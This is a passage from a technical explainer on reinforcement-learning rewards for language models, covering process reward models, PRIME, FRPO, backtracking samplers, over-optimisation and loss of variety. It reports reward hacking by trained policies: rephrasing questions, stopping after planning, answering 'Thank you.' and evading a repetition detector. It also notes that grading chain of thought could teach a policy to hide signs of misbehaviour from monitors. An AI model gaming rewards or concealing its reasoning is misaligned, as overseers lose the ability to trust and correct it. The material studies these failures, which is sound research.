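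The later steps do not cancel the credit, so the target distribution changes. In the L and R example with the reference as prover and α = 1, L keeps its credit of +0.3 and R keeps its credit of −0.3. The policy then settles at a probability of 0.98 for L.

A prover identical to the policy adds nothing, so the method needs one whose estimates of how much a step helps sometimes differ from the policy's. But a prover that is good at algebra might give a high score to the first step of an algebraic solution that the policy cannot finish. Setlur and colleagues prove, for an idealised update, that improvement grows with how sharply the prover distinguishes the policy's steps and shrinks when its scores conflict with the policy's own.

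The first test was a toy task in which a policy had to write a sequence containing a hidden subsequence of numbers from 1 to 15. The policy received an outcome reward of 1 only if it included the whole subsequence. With progress rewards from a suitable prover, it succeeded every time after 350 rounds of training and learned about ten times as fast as with the outcome reward alone. Much weaker or much stronger provers did not provide this benefit.

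In Gemma models trained on competition maths, progress rewards raised accuracy over the starting policies by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter model and 15% for the 9-billion-parameter model. These policies were more than 7% more accurate than those trained on outcome rewards alone, and they reached the same accuracy in about a sixth as many training iterations. Earlier attempts with automatically labelled PRMs had gained only 1–2%. The best prover for both models was the original 2-billion-parameter model, although both policies overtook it within a few updates.

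When steps were rewarded for their value, measured as a strong prover's success rate, instead of their progress, the policy learned to rephrase the question and never solve it. Each rephrasing earned a high reward because the prover was still likely to succeed from there, although the step made no progress.

### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, which needs no step labels and no separate stage for training a PRM. It uses the log-ratio scores from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. The policy, the PRM and a frozen reference all start as copies of the same fine-tuned model, and each round has four stages:

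1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks them.
2. The PRM scores every token by β log(π_PRM/π_ref), with β = 0.05.
3. The PRM trains on the same answers, learning to predict from its total score whether each one is right.
4. The policy trains on the checked outcomes plus the token scores, using PPO's clipped update.

β here only sets the scale of the scores. The KL penalty on the policy is zero, so there is no unique π* for PRIME to reach.

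The token scores along an answer add up to the PRM's estimate of the log-odds that the answer is right. Suppose an answer has three tokens that score 0.5, −0.2 and 1.1. The total is 1.4, so the PRM gives the answer an 80% chance of being right, and the policy receives 1.4 on top of the reward for the checked outcome. Without a KL penalty, the outcome reward alone would leave all policies that are always right tied. The token scores break the tie in favour of the right answers that the PRM scores highest.

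Each token's credit is the sum of the scores from that token onwards. In this example, the sums are 1.4, 0.9 and 1.1. Each sum equals the answer's total score minus the scores of earlier tokens. Those tokens are already fixed when the policy chooses the next one, so subtracting their scores can reduce noise but cannot, on average, favour one choice over another. By this argument, although PRIME scores every token, it amounts to outcome training with a second, learned outcome reward.

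An experiment in which Cui and colleagues used the same PRM in two ways supports this reading. In one run, they subtracted the scores of the earlier tokens from the checked outcome, as PPO does with its critic, and accuracy did not improve. In the other, they added the scores of the remaining tokens, and the policy did much better. The credits in the two runs differ by the PRM's total for the whole answer, which is the same for every token. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as rewards than as value estimates, but their formulas suggest a narrower explanation, that the benefit came from a graded judgement of the finished answer.

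PRIME's formula also makes an answer's total score depend on its length. It takes each token's score and subtracts the average token score of the other answers to the same prompt. If that average is positive, a longer answer has more subtracted in total.

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* tested PRIME on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. After 240 training steps, the average score on seven maths and coding tests had risen from 28.8% to 41.0% with PRIME and to 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. On AIME 2024 the two runs tied at 20%. PRIME reached the same training reward as the outcome-only run in 40% of the steps. Each step took 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), so PRIME needed about half the total time. The advantage persisted in longer runs and in runs with 16 answers per prompt, and PRIME also improved GRPO and PPO.

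Updating the PRM while training the policy mattered a great deal. Cui and colleagues first trained one PRM on 500,000 extra examples and then left it fixed, and it became less accurate as the policy changed. A PRM without this earlier training, which learned only from the policy's current answers, became more accurate and produced a better policy.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that PRMs of this type are trained on total scores for finished answers but used to score unfinished ones. The training loss doesn't determine how a total of 1.4 should be divided among three tokens. If the token scores mostly act as a baseline, a poor division adds noise without moving the target. A poor division would do more damage in a search that uses the score of an unfinished answer to decide whether to continue from it.

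### FRPO and the future KL penalty

The KL penalty can itself supply credit for each token, without a PRM. In GRPO, the usual penalty in the loss leaves out how an early token changes the penalties that come later. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, put this part back. Their method, FRPO, gives each token the credit

A − β × (sum of log(π/π_ref) over this token and all later ones)

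where A is GRPO's advantage for the answer. If A is 1.73, β is 0.1 and the log-ratios of three tokens are 0.7, 0 and 0.3, the credits are 1.63, 1.70 and 1.70.

FRPO adds no new reward, so it keeps the target of the penalised objective. At π*, β times the sum of the remaining log-ratios equals the reward minus the soft value before the token. Subtracting this from the reward leaves that soft value, which is the same whichever token comes next, so no token has an advantage and training stops. As in ordinary GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives each question its own effective KL coefficient.

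If a developer subtracts the KL penalty from the rewards before normalising them within the group, a tiny penalty can become a large signal. Suppose all four answers to a question are right, β is 0.001 and their total log-ratios are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The rewards fall from 1 to 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. After normalisation, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as if some of the answers had been wrong. Yao and colleagues report that training collapsed for all three models they tried when they did this. Shah and colleagues found that training was stable when they subtracted the penalty from the reward, so the collapse must depend on something else, such as the normalisation.

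The three models were versions of Qwen3, trained on about 12,000 maths problems. The table shows their average scores across six maths tests. A score is the share of problems that a model answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts.

| | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2% | 47.5% | 55.6% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
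| GRPO, penalty in the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| FRPO | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

FRPO led on all six tests for the largest model, but on only two for the middle one. The reported error margins come from resampling the answers, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if Yao and colleagues repeated the training. The method takes about ten lines of code and no extra passes through a model. For the smallest model, penalising KL(π ‖ π_ref) worked better than penalising KL(π_ref ‖ π), whereas Zhang and Ba found the reverse when they trained a model to use a search engine.

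### Choosing steps during generation

A developer can also use the scores during generation, without changing the policy's weights. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, also called reranking. Beam search applies the scores earlier, while solutions are unfinished. It keeps a fixed number of these partial solutions, samples a few possible next steps for each, and continues only from the steps with the highest scores.

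Setlur and colleagues ran a beam search that sampled three next steps at a time and scored them by the policy's success rate plus the prover's progress. It was over 8% more accurate than reranking with an outcome model for the same amount of computation. They report that it was 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient as reranking in their abstract, but 5 to 10 times in their detailed results. It was also about eight times as efficient as a beam search that used only the success rate. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the larger model itself, so the strongest prover was not always the best one.

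Beam search does not sample from π*, even with perfect scores. In the L and R example, a beam of width one always keeps L if it has sampled both, whereas the target at β = 0.25 gives R a probability of 21%. This may not matter to someone who wants one right answer, but Rohatgi and colleagues give a case in which methods designed to maximise reward get less reward than methods designed to sample from the target, even though both have the exact values.

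Resampling each step using the formula for the target's next step produces samples from π*. When the constraint is strictly right-or-wrong, the average of exp(r/β) in that formula becomes the reference policy's success rate.

Scoring each step can greatly reduce the sampling needed. In the three-letter example, where the reward forbids c, an acceptable answer of 20 letters turns up about once in 3,300 attempts. A sampler given the success rate after each letter rejects every c immediately, so it needs to draw only about 30 letters.

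### How small errors accumulate

The success rates usually come from a trained network, so they contain errors. In the three-letter example, overestimating the success rate by 10% after every "a" makes the sampler write "a" slightly too often at every position. The table gives the total variation distance between the sampler and the target, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event.

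| Length of the answer | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 10 letters | 0.06 |
| 100 letters | 0.19 |
| 1,000 letters | 0.55 |
| 10,000 letters | 0.98 |

The maximum distance is 1, so at 10,000 letters the two distributions hardly overlap. Every answer still avoids c and gets full reward, but the balance between a and b is wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to the size of the error times the square root of the length, until it approaches its maximum.

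A late score can be as harmful as a wrong one. In the second example, 0 and 1 are chosen at random under the reference distribution, while 1 has a probability of about 73% under the target. The estimated value is correct but arrives one position late, so both candidates have the same score when the sampler chooses between them. The sampler therefore produces the reference distribution. After the choice, the score does indicate whether the last digit was good, which would help a sampler that could go back.

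### Backtracking with VGB

VGB, the sampler that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can delete its last step. It moves through a tree in which each point is an unfinished answer. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise it extends the answer or deletes the last step, with these weights:

- extending by a step: reference probability of the step × estimated value after it
- deleting the last step: estimated value of the current answer

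Suppose the current answer in the three-letter example ends in *b* and has a value of *v*. Values rise by half with each acceptable letter, so the weights should be 0.5*v* for adding *a*, 0.5*v* for adding *b*, 0 for adding *c* and *v* for deleting the last letter. A 10% error raises the weight for adding *a* to 0.55*v*, so VGB adds *a* slightly too often. But if the current answer ends in *a*, the same error raises the weight for deleting it to 1.1*v*, so VGB also deletes *a* slightly too often.

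These errors cancel exactly for finished answers. From a finished answer, the sampler can only step back to the unfinished one before it, and in the long run it visits each finished answer in proportion to the answer's reference probability times its estimated value. If a program checks finished answers and supplies their true values, these visits match the target distribution. Errors in the estimated values of unfinished answers then affect only how long the sampler takes to reach that distribution.

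VGB's proven number of moves per run grows with the square of the answer's length. A run may end on an unfinished answer and have to start again, so the total grows with the cube. A modification reduces the total to the square, but for 1,000 tokens that is still about a million moves, ignoring constants. Without a reliable final check, the guarantee is weaker, and VGB is only proven to give most of the target's typical answers a probability not too much smaller than the target does.

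The experiments used a simplified version of VGB that stops at the first finished answer. On the three-letter task with trained value estimates, it came closer to the target than step-by-step resampling did, and its advantage grew with length. The experiments also compared VGB with two standard block-by-block methods on sequences of 32 brackets, generated by a small language model built for the task. Neither method was both more accurate and more varied than VGB at any setting.

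The results were less clear on a more realistic task, in which Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better, with an error of 70 compared with 92 for the other method. The difference between the two methods on the types of data in the tests was within the margin of error. The outputs in these tasks are much shorter than a modern reasoning trace, and Rohatgi and colleagues say that the benefits mostly require extra computation.

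### DeepSeek-R1 and later attempts

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, was trained on automatically checked outcomes. Cui and colleagues list three obstacles to using PRMs in large-scale reinforcement learning and report that similar conclusions led DeepSeek to leave PRMs out of R1's training. First, it is hard to define a step, or to decide whether a wrong step that rules out a bad approach deserves a low score. Second, a PRM has to keep learning as the policy changes, or the policy will exploit its errors, and new step labels are too expensive to collect continually. Third, training the PRM adds an expensive stage, since estimating step labels from sampled endings takes about ten times as many samples as scoring whole answers.

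PRIME avoids most of these problems because it scores tokens, learns from outcomes that training already collects, and starts its reward model as a copy of the initial policy, with no separate reward training. Progress rewards still need a trained PRM, but a fixed one kept helping throughout the Gemma runs. These results show that PRMs can improve reinforcement learning, but not that DeepSeek misjudged their value for R1, because the models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and R1 was a far larger project.

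Step scores seem well suited to agents that act over many steps, since one outcome may otherwise be the only feedback on hundreds of actions. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the log-ratio method to such agents. It compares two attempts at the same task and trains the PRM with a DPO loss, using the policy that produced the attempts as the reference. This requires only a judgement of which attempt went better, whereas PRIME requires outcomes that are either right or wrong. The step scores again add up to a learned score for the whole attempt, so the method moves the target in the same way as PRIME.

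An agent's environment also involves chance. A potential still cancels because each step's bonus depends on what actually happened, whereas log-ratios leave out the effect of chance.

Oh and colleagues used log-ratios only to judge agents, without changing the policy. In one test, they used the scores to pick the best of eight attempts at a task. This helped most on simulated shopping and airline bookings, where varied attempts were useful. In another, they used the scores to find the step at which a group of agents went wrong, and did nearly as well as a method trained for that purpose. They chose the best way of combining token scores separately for each task, which makes the results look better than they would with a rule fixed in advance.

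### When step scores help

Step scores help most when success is rare. Suppose a problem takes three steps and the policy gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts. In a batch of 64 attempts, there is a 94% chance that none succeeds, in which case the outcomes give GRPO no learning signal. But about six of the 64 will have got the first step right, and a local score can reward them. In the Gemma experiments, a policy trained with progress rewards and then run with beam search solved, in 16 or 32 attempts, problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256.

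If the policy already succeeds half the time in a few steps, the group average does most of this work at no extra cost.

Step scores are both more useful and riskier for longer answers. A single outcome gives less information about each step of a long answer, so there is more to gain from scoring steps individually. But a consistent scoring error can also accumulate over more steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and lets a model exploit steps with falsely high scores.

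The labels also have to be accurate in proportion to the values they estimate, which is hardest when success is rare. If one step leads to success 1% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, an error of one percentage point can reverse their order. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient sampler is guaranteed to come close to the target when only the absolute error of the values is limited. Setlur and colleagues found a related trade-off when they collected labels for beam search. With a small budget, it was better to label steps from many different solutions than to sample more endings from each step to make each label less noisy, but with a larger budget the reverse was true.

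## What happens when the score is wrong

More samples, a better gradient or a longer run will help a policy that has not reached a good target, but they do harm when a faulty reward defines the target, because they bring the policy closer to the wrong distribution.

If the reward model scores one answer Δ too high and all the others correctly, the formula for π* multiplies that answer's odds by exp(Δ/β). An error of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

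Suppose the A, B, C example has a fourth answer, D, which is worthless. Its true reward is 0, but the reward model gives it 3, the highest score of any answer. The reference policy gives D a probability of 0.001, taken from A's probability.

| β | Probability of D | Measured reward | True reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| → ∞ | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 1.08 | 1.06 | 0.31 |
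| 0.5 | 4.6% | 1.65 | 1.51 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 34% | 2.30 | 1.28 | 3.05 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 3.00 | 0.01 | 6.86 |

The measured reward keeps rising down the table, but the true reward rises at first and then falls far below that of the untrained reference. This pattern is called over-optimisation. A run with β = 0.1 that stopped early, near the distribution in the β = 0.5 row, would have a much higher true reward than one that reached its target distribution.

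### The gold-reward experiments

Measuring true reward with human raters would take a very large number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, through PPO or best-of-n sampling, and used the gold model's scores as the true reward.

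The gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. A large b means over-optimisation sets in early. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

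Larger proxy reward models and more labels both led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. This is weak evidence that stronger policies don't overoptimise at a lower KL, since only two policy sizes were compared.

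Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but the gold reward at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty acted like early stopping, changing where a run ended on the curve of gold reward against KL but not the curve itself. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, a KL penalty protects against a bad reward model only by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, and a developer can get the same protection by stopping training at the right moment.

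Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Then each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so more optimisation never makes the policy worse.

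The gold model is a neural network from the same family as its proxies, so they may share mistakes that people would not make. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they would want if they saw everything, as in the earlier example of hidden error messages.

### The same curve without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss. They ran each method at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries against the ones in the dataset.

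With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the permitted KL grew. IPO was the least affected, consistent with its fixed margin, and the smallest model was the most affected. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the data are stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for a particular formula.

Many runs with a loose KL constraint performed best after a quarter of the data and began to decline before completing one pass through the dataset. Ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorises examples it sees repeatedly, is therefore a poor explanation for this decline.

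Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to DPO's loss, which, as described earlier, leaves answers outside the pairs unconstrained. In RLHF, an overestimated answer affects the policy only once the policy samples it, and the KL penalty then discourages the policy from favouring it. In DPO, the implicit reward and the policy are the same object, so if the implicit reward of an unseen answer is too high by Δ, its odds are already too high by a factor of exp(Δ/β).

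Rafailov and colleagues checked the mechanism in a toy task, where a small network chooses one of three branches at each level of a tree. They first trained it to imitate one path, then trained it on a single comparison between that path and another. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths that appeared in neither training step, and both paths in the comparison became less likely.

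The training statistics are of little use for predicting when the win rate will fall. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out comparisons was closely related to the win rate. The log-probabilities of the preferred answers fell (likelihood displacement) both while the win rate improved and while it later declined, so this fall was ambiguous too. The best-known fault of DPO models is that their answers are too long, but penalising length changed the shape of the win-rate curve without removing the decline. Developers therefore have to judge fresh samples to know when to stop training.

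### Heavy-tailed errors

So far the KL penalty has limited the damage, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail to do so if extreme scores are too common. This can happen when the rewards of the reference policy's answers have a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that the chance of a reward above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

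If rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. Suppose the reference gives answers with a reward above x with probability 1/x³. A policy can copy the reference except that, once in a hundred times, it gives an answer with a reward above 1,000. These answers have an average reward of 1,500, so they raise the policy's average by about 15, with a KL of 0.15. Giving an answer with a reward above 100,000 once in ten thousand times raises the average by the same amount, with a KL of 0.0024. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 15 would require a KL of at least 112.

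When the true quality of answers is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can't be noticeably better than it, so the whole gain in score comes from errors in the score. The target distribution π* is normalised by Z, the average of exp(r/β) over the reference. For a heavy-tailed reward, that average is infinite at every β, so π* doesn't exist and the objective has no maximum.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the example, the reference produces an answer with a reward above 1,000 once in a billion answers, so a policy that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never sample one. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together in training, in which case true quality might still improve.

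They also tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores and found that they mostly do not. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with a small reward model based on Pythia and with Starling 7B-alpha, and 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model with Starling alone. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. An automatic search for token sequences that Starling overrates also found nothing dangerous. Using the best one in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both reward models were modest open ones, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of reward, some of which are heavy-tailed by nature, such as the profit of an agent that trades shares.

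Capping the reward restores a finite Z, but the trading agent would then have no incentive to account for very large gains and losses. A cap also helps little when β is tiny. A right-or-wrong reward can be off by at most 1, but at β = 0.001 an error of that size multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰.

Light tails alone do not make a score safe to optimise. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β raises true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues measured a fall in true quality, which is consistent with this result only if one of the conditions failed, probably independence. For example, suppose true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is exact except for middling answers, those with quality between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with a standard deviation of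 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet nearly all the answers with extremely high scores are middling, because huge errors are more common than huge quality.

### Ensembles and refreshed reward models

One remedy is to train several reward models and treat an answer's score as unreliable when the models disagree. If one model in four overrates D by 3 and the others score it correctly, the average is too high by only 0.75. At β = 0.1, the factor by which the target inflates D's odds then drops from about ten trillion to about 1,800. Taking the lowest of the four scores would remove the error, but it would also underrate good answers that any one model scores too low. Neither method corrects a mistake that all four models learned from the same labels. Rafailov and colleagues cite two 2023 papers on ensembles whose titles summarise their findings. Coste and colleagues report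 that ensembles help mitigate over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues report that they mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Another remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's answers and refit the reward model, so that its training data keep up with the policy. Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, every stage gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)). The k stages together gain

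d(a − b log d + b log k)

so refreshing adds b d log k. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four. The formula also moves the peak to k times the distance and makes it k times as high, which obviously can't continue for ever. Gao and colleagues say that it must break down beyond some number of stages, and that it assumes constant a and b and distances that add up. It is a prediction from the fitted curve, and they did not run the stages. The experiments with PRIME described earlier point the same way, since a PRM that kept learning from the policy's answers did better than a fixed one.

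### Adding up step scores, or taking the lowest

A PRM gives the policy more scores to exploit, and how the developer combines them matters as much as their accuracy. Reinforcement learning usually adds rewards up. If a PRM gives every acceptable step 0.9 and β is 0.1, each harmless extra step multiplies a solution's weight in the target by e⁹, or about 8,100, before the reference's probability of writing that step is counted. The target therefore favours the padded solution whenever the reference would write the extra step more often than once in 8,100 times, and the same is true of each further step.

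Negative scores for wrong steps create a different loophole. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Stop Summation* and propose PURE, which values a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. The table shows an invented solution with two planning steps followed by two wrong steps. Under the sum, a step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. Under the minimum, every step up to the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get nothing.

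| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says what to find | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Plans the calculation | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Makes a mistake | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Builds on the mistake | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

If the step scores are summed, training makes the planning more likely and the attempt less likely. A policy that plans and then stops would score 1.8 instead of 1.1. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, policies learned to do this and stopped solving problems. If the minimum is used instead, a failed solution reinforces none of its steps, much as in training on outcomes. The step credits then amount to a single reward for the finished answer, equal to its lowest step score, so the method still has a well-defined target.

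Cheng and colleagues fitted a PRM to the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step* and trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems. When they summed the step scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the model's average over five maths tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. When they used the minimum step score instead, the average reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers alone, and the model matched that method's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the updates.

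Scoring a solution by its lowest step score delayed exploitation of the PRM but did not prevent it. At update 270 the PRM's scores kept rising while the share of right answers fell sharply, and by then the policy was answering with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A PRM of this type reads from left to right, so it scores a polite opening before it can detect that no solution follows. The same collapse happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. The 49.3% comes from the best version of the model saved before the collapse. Using the minimum also reverses the incentive to pad. A further step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the safest solution has hardly any steps.

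Checking the final answer closes this loophole. When Cheng and colleagues supplied answer keys for only a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and average accuracy rose to 53.3%. That was 5 points higher than with checked answers alone, but most of the lead comes from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The leads for the other two base models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are probably a better guide to the typical gain.

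Checking the final answer can also miss bad solutions. In a run with doubled PRM rewards, the policy began to write very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. They passed the answer check, the PRM had not been trained on such text and did not penalise it, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues then gave zero reward to answers that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

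### Training a PRM against an adversary

A developer can train a second model to look for a PRM's weaknesses before the policy finds them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to rewrite a step in a correct solution so that the step becomes wrong. The generator's reward is 1 if the PRM accepts the wrong step, 0 if the PRM rejects it and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM's reward is 1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. Both are Llama-3.1-8B models, trained alternately. Half of the PRM's training examples are genuine steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still recognise earlier kinds of error.

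A program, rather than a person, labels the rewritten steps. It compares the numbers, names and order of operations in each step with the reference solution, so the PRM learns the program's mistakes too. The generator's errors became subtler as training went on. In a problem about dice, it first miscounted the odd faces, but by the end its error was to take a plain average of probabilities instead of a weighted one.

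Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four language models through five maths benchmarks, and report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing PRM, but the individual scores they list give an average gain of about 2.3 points. When they used the PRM as the reward for training Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% for outcome rewards and 83.0% for the competing PRM. These accuracies were measured at the end of training, so they don't show how much longer training could continue before the policy learned to exploit the PRM, as eventually happened with PURE.

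The PRM also caught a division by zero in a solution that still reached the right answer, a kind of mistake that outcome-based labels tend to miss. But it accepted solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, such as using the alternating series test on a series that does not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produces such errors. An adversary can only harden a PRM against the mistakes that the adversary produces, and a policy under training may produce others.

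### Scoring the written reasoning

Scoring written reasoning may change what a model writes rather than what it does. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for signs of misbehaviour, and a policy rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to leave those signs out. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice is not to show the chain of thought to automated graders during reinforcement learning, but graders saw it by accident in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines the evidence that this did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

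## Loss of variety and of earlier abilities

Even when the reward is accurate, training can make a policy's answers less varied than the reference policy's, or cause it to lose abilities that the reward doesn't measure. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF generalised better to new prompts than supervised fine-tuning did, but produced much less varied answers. Researchers have since reported similar losses in models trained with verifiable rewards.

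The lost variety has three main explanations. The target distribution may itself be narrow, the reverse KL may draw the policy towards only some of the target's peaks, or the policy may never sample the answers that would broaden it.

### How narrow the target is

Dividing the formula for π* at one answer by the same formula at another cancels Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

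If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio of the answers' probabilities stays the same as in the reference policy. For example, two right answers with equal rewards and reference probabilities of 0.50 and 0.005 keep a ratio of 100 to 1 at every β.

Two poems might be equally likely under the reference and almost equally good, with rewards that differ by 0.1. If β is 0.01, the target distribution makes the higher-scoring poem e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other.

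GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude from this ratio that a policy can lose variety by solving its training problem correctly. They point out that β = 0.001 is a common setting, at which a gap of 0.1 gives a factor of about 10⁴³. Juneja and colleagues argue instead that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives every answer some probability. The optimum does, but a probability of one in 22,000 is of little use to someone who wants ten different poems.

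For equally rewarded answers, the target is no narrower than the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that training can still narrow the policy. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, across a range of β values, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one number. Most settled on 1, which the base model already preferred. The target keeps that preference, so the runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached it.

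### How training narrows the policy further

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the way that expected reward weights each outcome by its current probability. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per outcome, exact gradient training on the reward alone gives

rate of change of log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward.

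Suppose two right answers start with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.005, and wrong answers make up the remaining 0.495. Both right answers have an advantage of 0.495, so probability times advantage, pa, is about 0.25 for the common one and 0.0025 for the rare one. When the policy reaches 99% accuracy, the common answer has gone from 100 times as likely as the rare one to nearly 1,000 times as likely.

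Sinha and colleagues go too far in saying that collapse is inevitable under expected reward and that their equation holds even with KL regularisation. A KL penalty adds a term to the equation, and the penalised objective has only one optimum, where the ratio is 100 to 1. But the pull back towards that ratio can be very weak. At β = 0.001, a ratio ten times too large changes the difference between the two answers' penalised rewards by only 0.002, so a run may end long before the penalty corrects the ratio.

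Sampling makes the problem worse. An answer with a probability of 0.005 has only an 8% chance of appearing in a group of 16. Even two answers that start out equally likely can become unequal, because a batch that happens to contain more of one reinforces it more, which makes the next batch likely to contain still more of it. This could explain the runs that settled on 2.

### Whether the direction of the KL matters

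The 2026 conference version of the paper by GX-Chen and colleagues argues that the regulariser determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises. In its view, the usual advice to use the forward KL for variety, because it is mass-covering, overlooks these two roles.

With the penalty KL(π_ref ‖ π), the optimal policy is βπ_ref(y)/(c − r(y)). GRPO's K3 estimator unintentionally produces the same distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with this penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. If π_ref makes one of two equally rewarded answers 100 times as likely as the other, the optimal policy does too, under either this penalty or KL(π ‖ π_ref).

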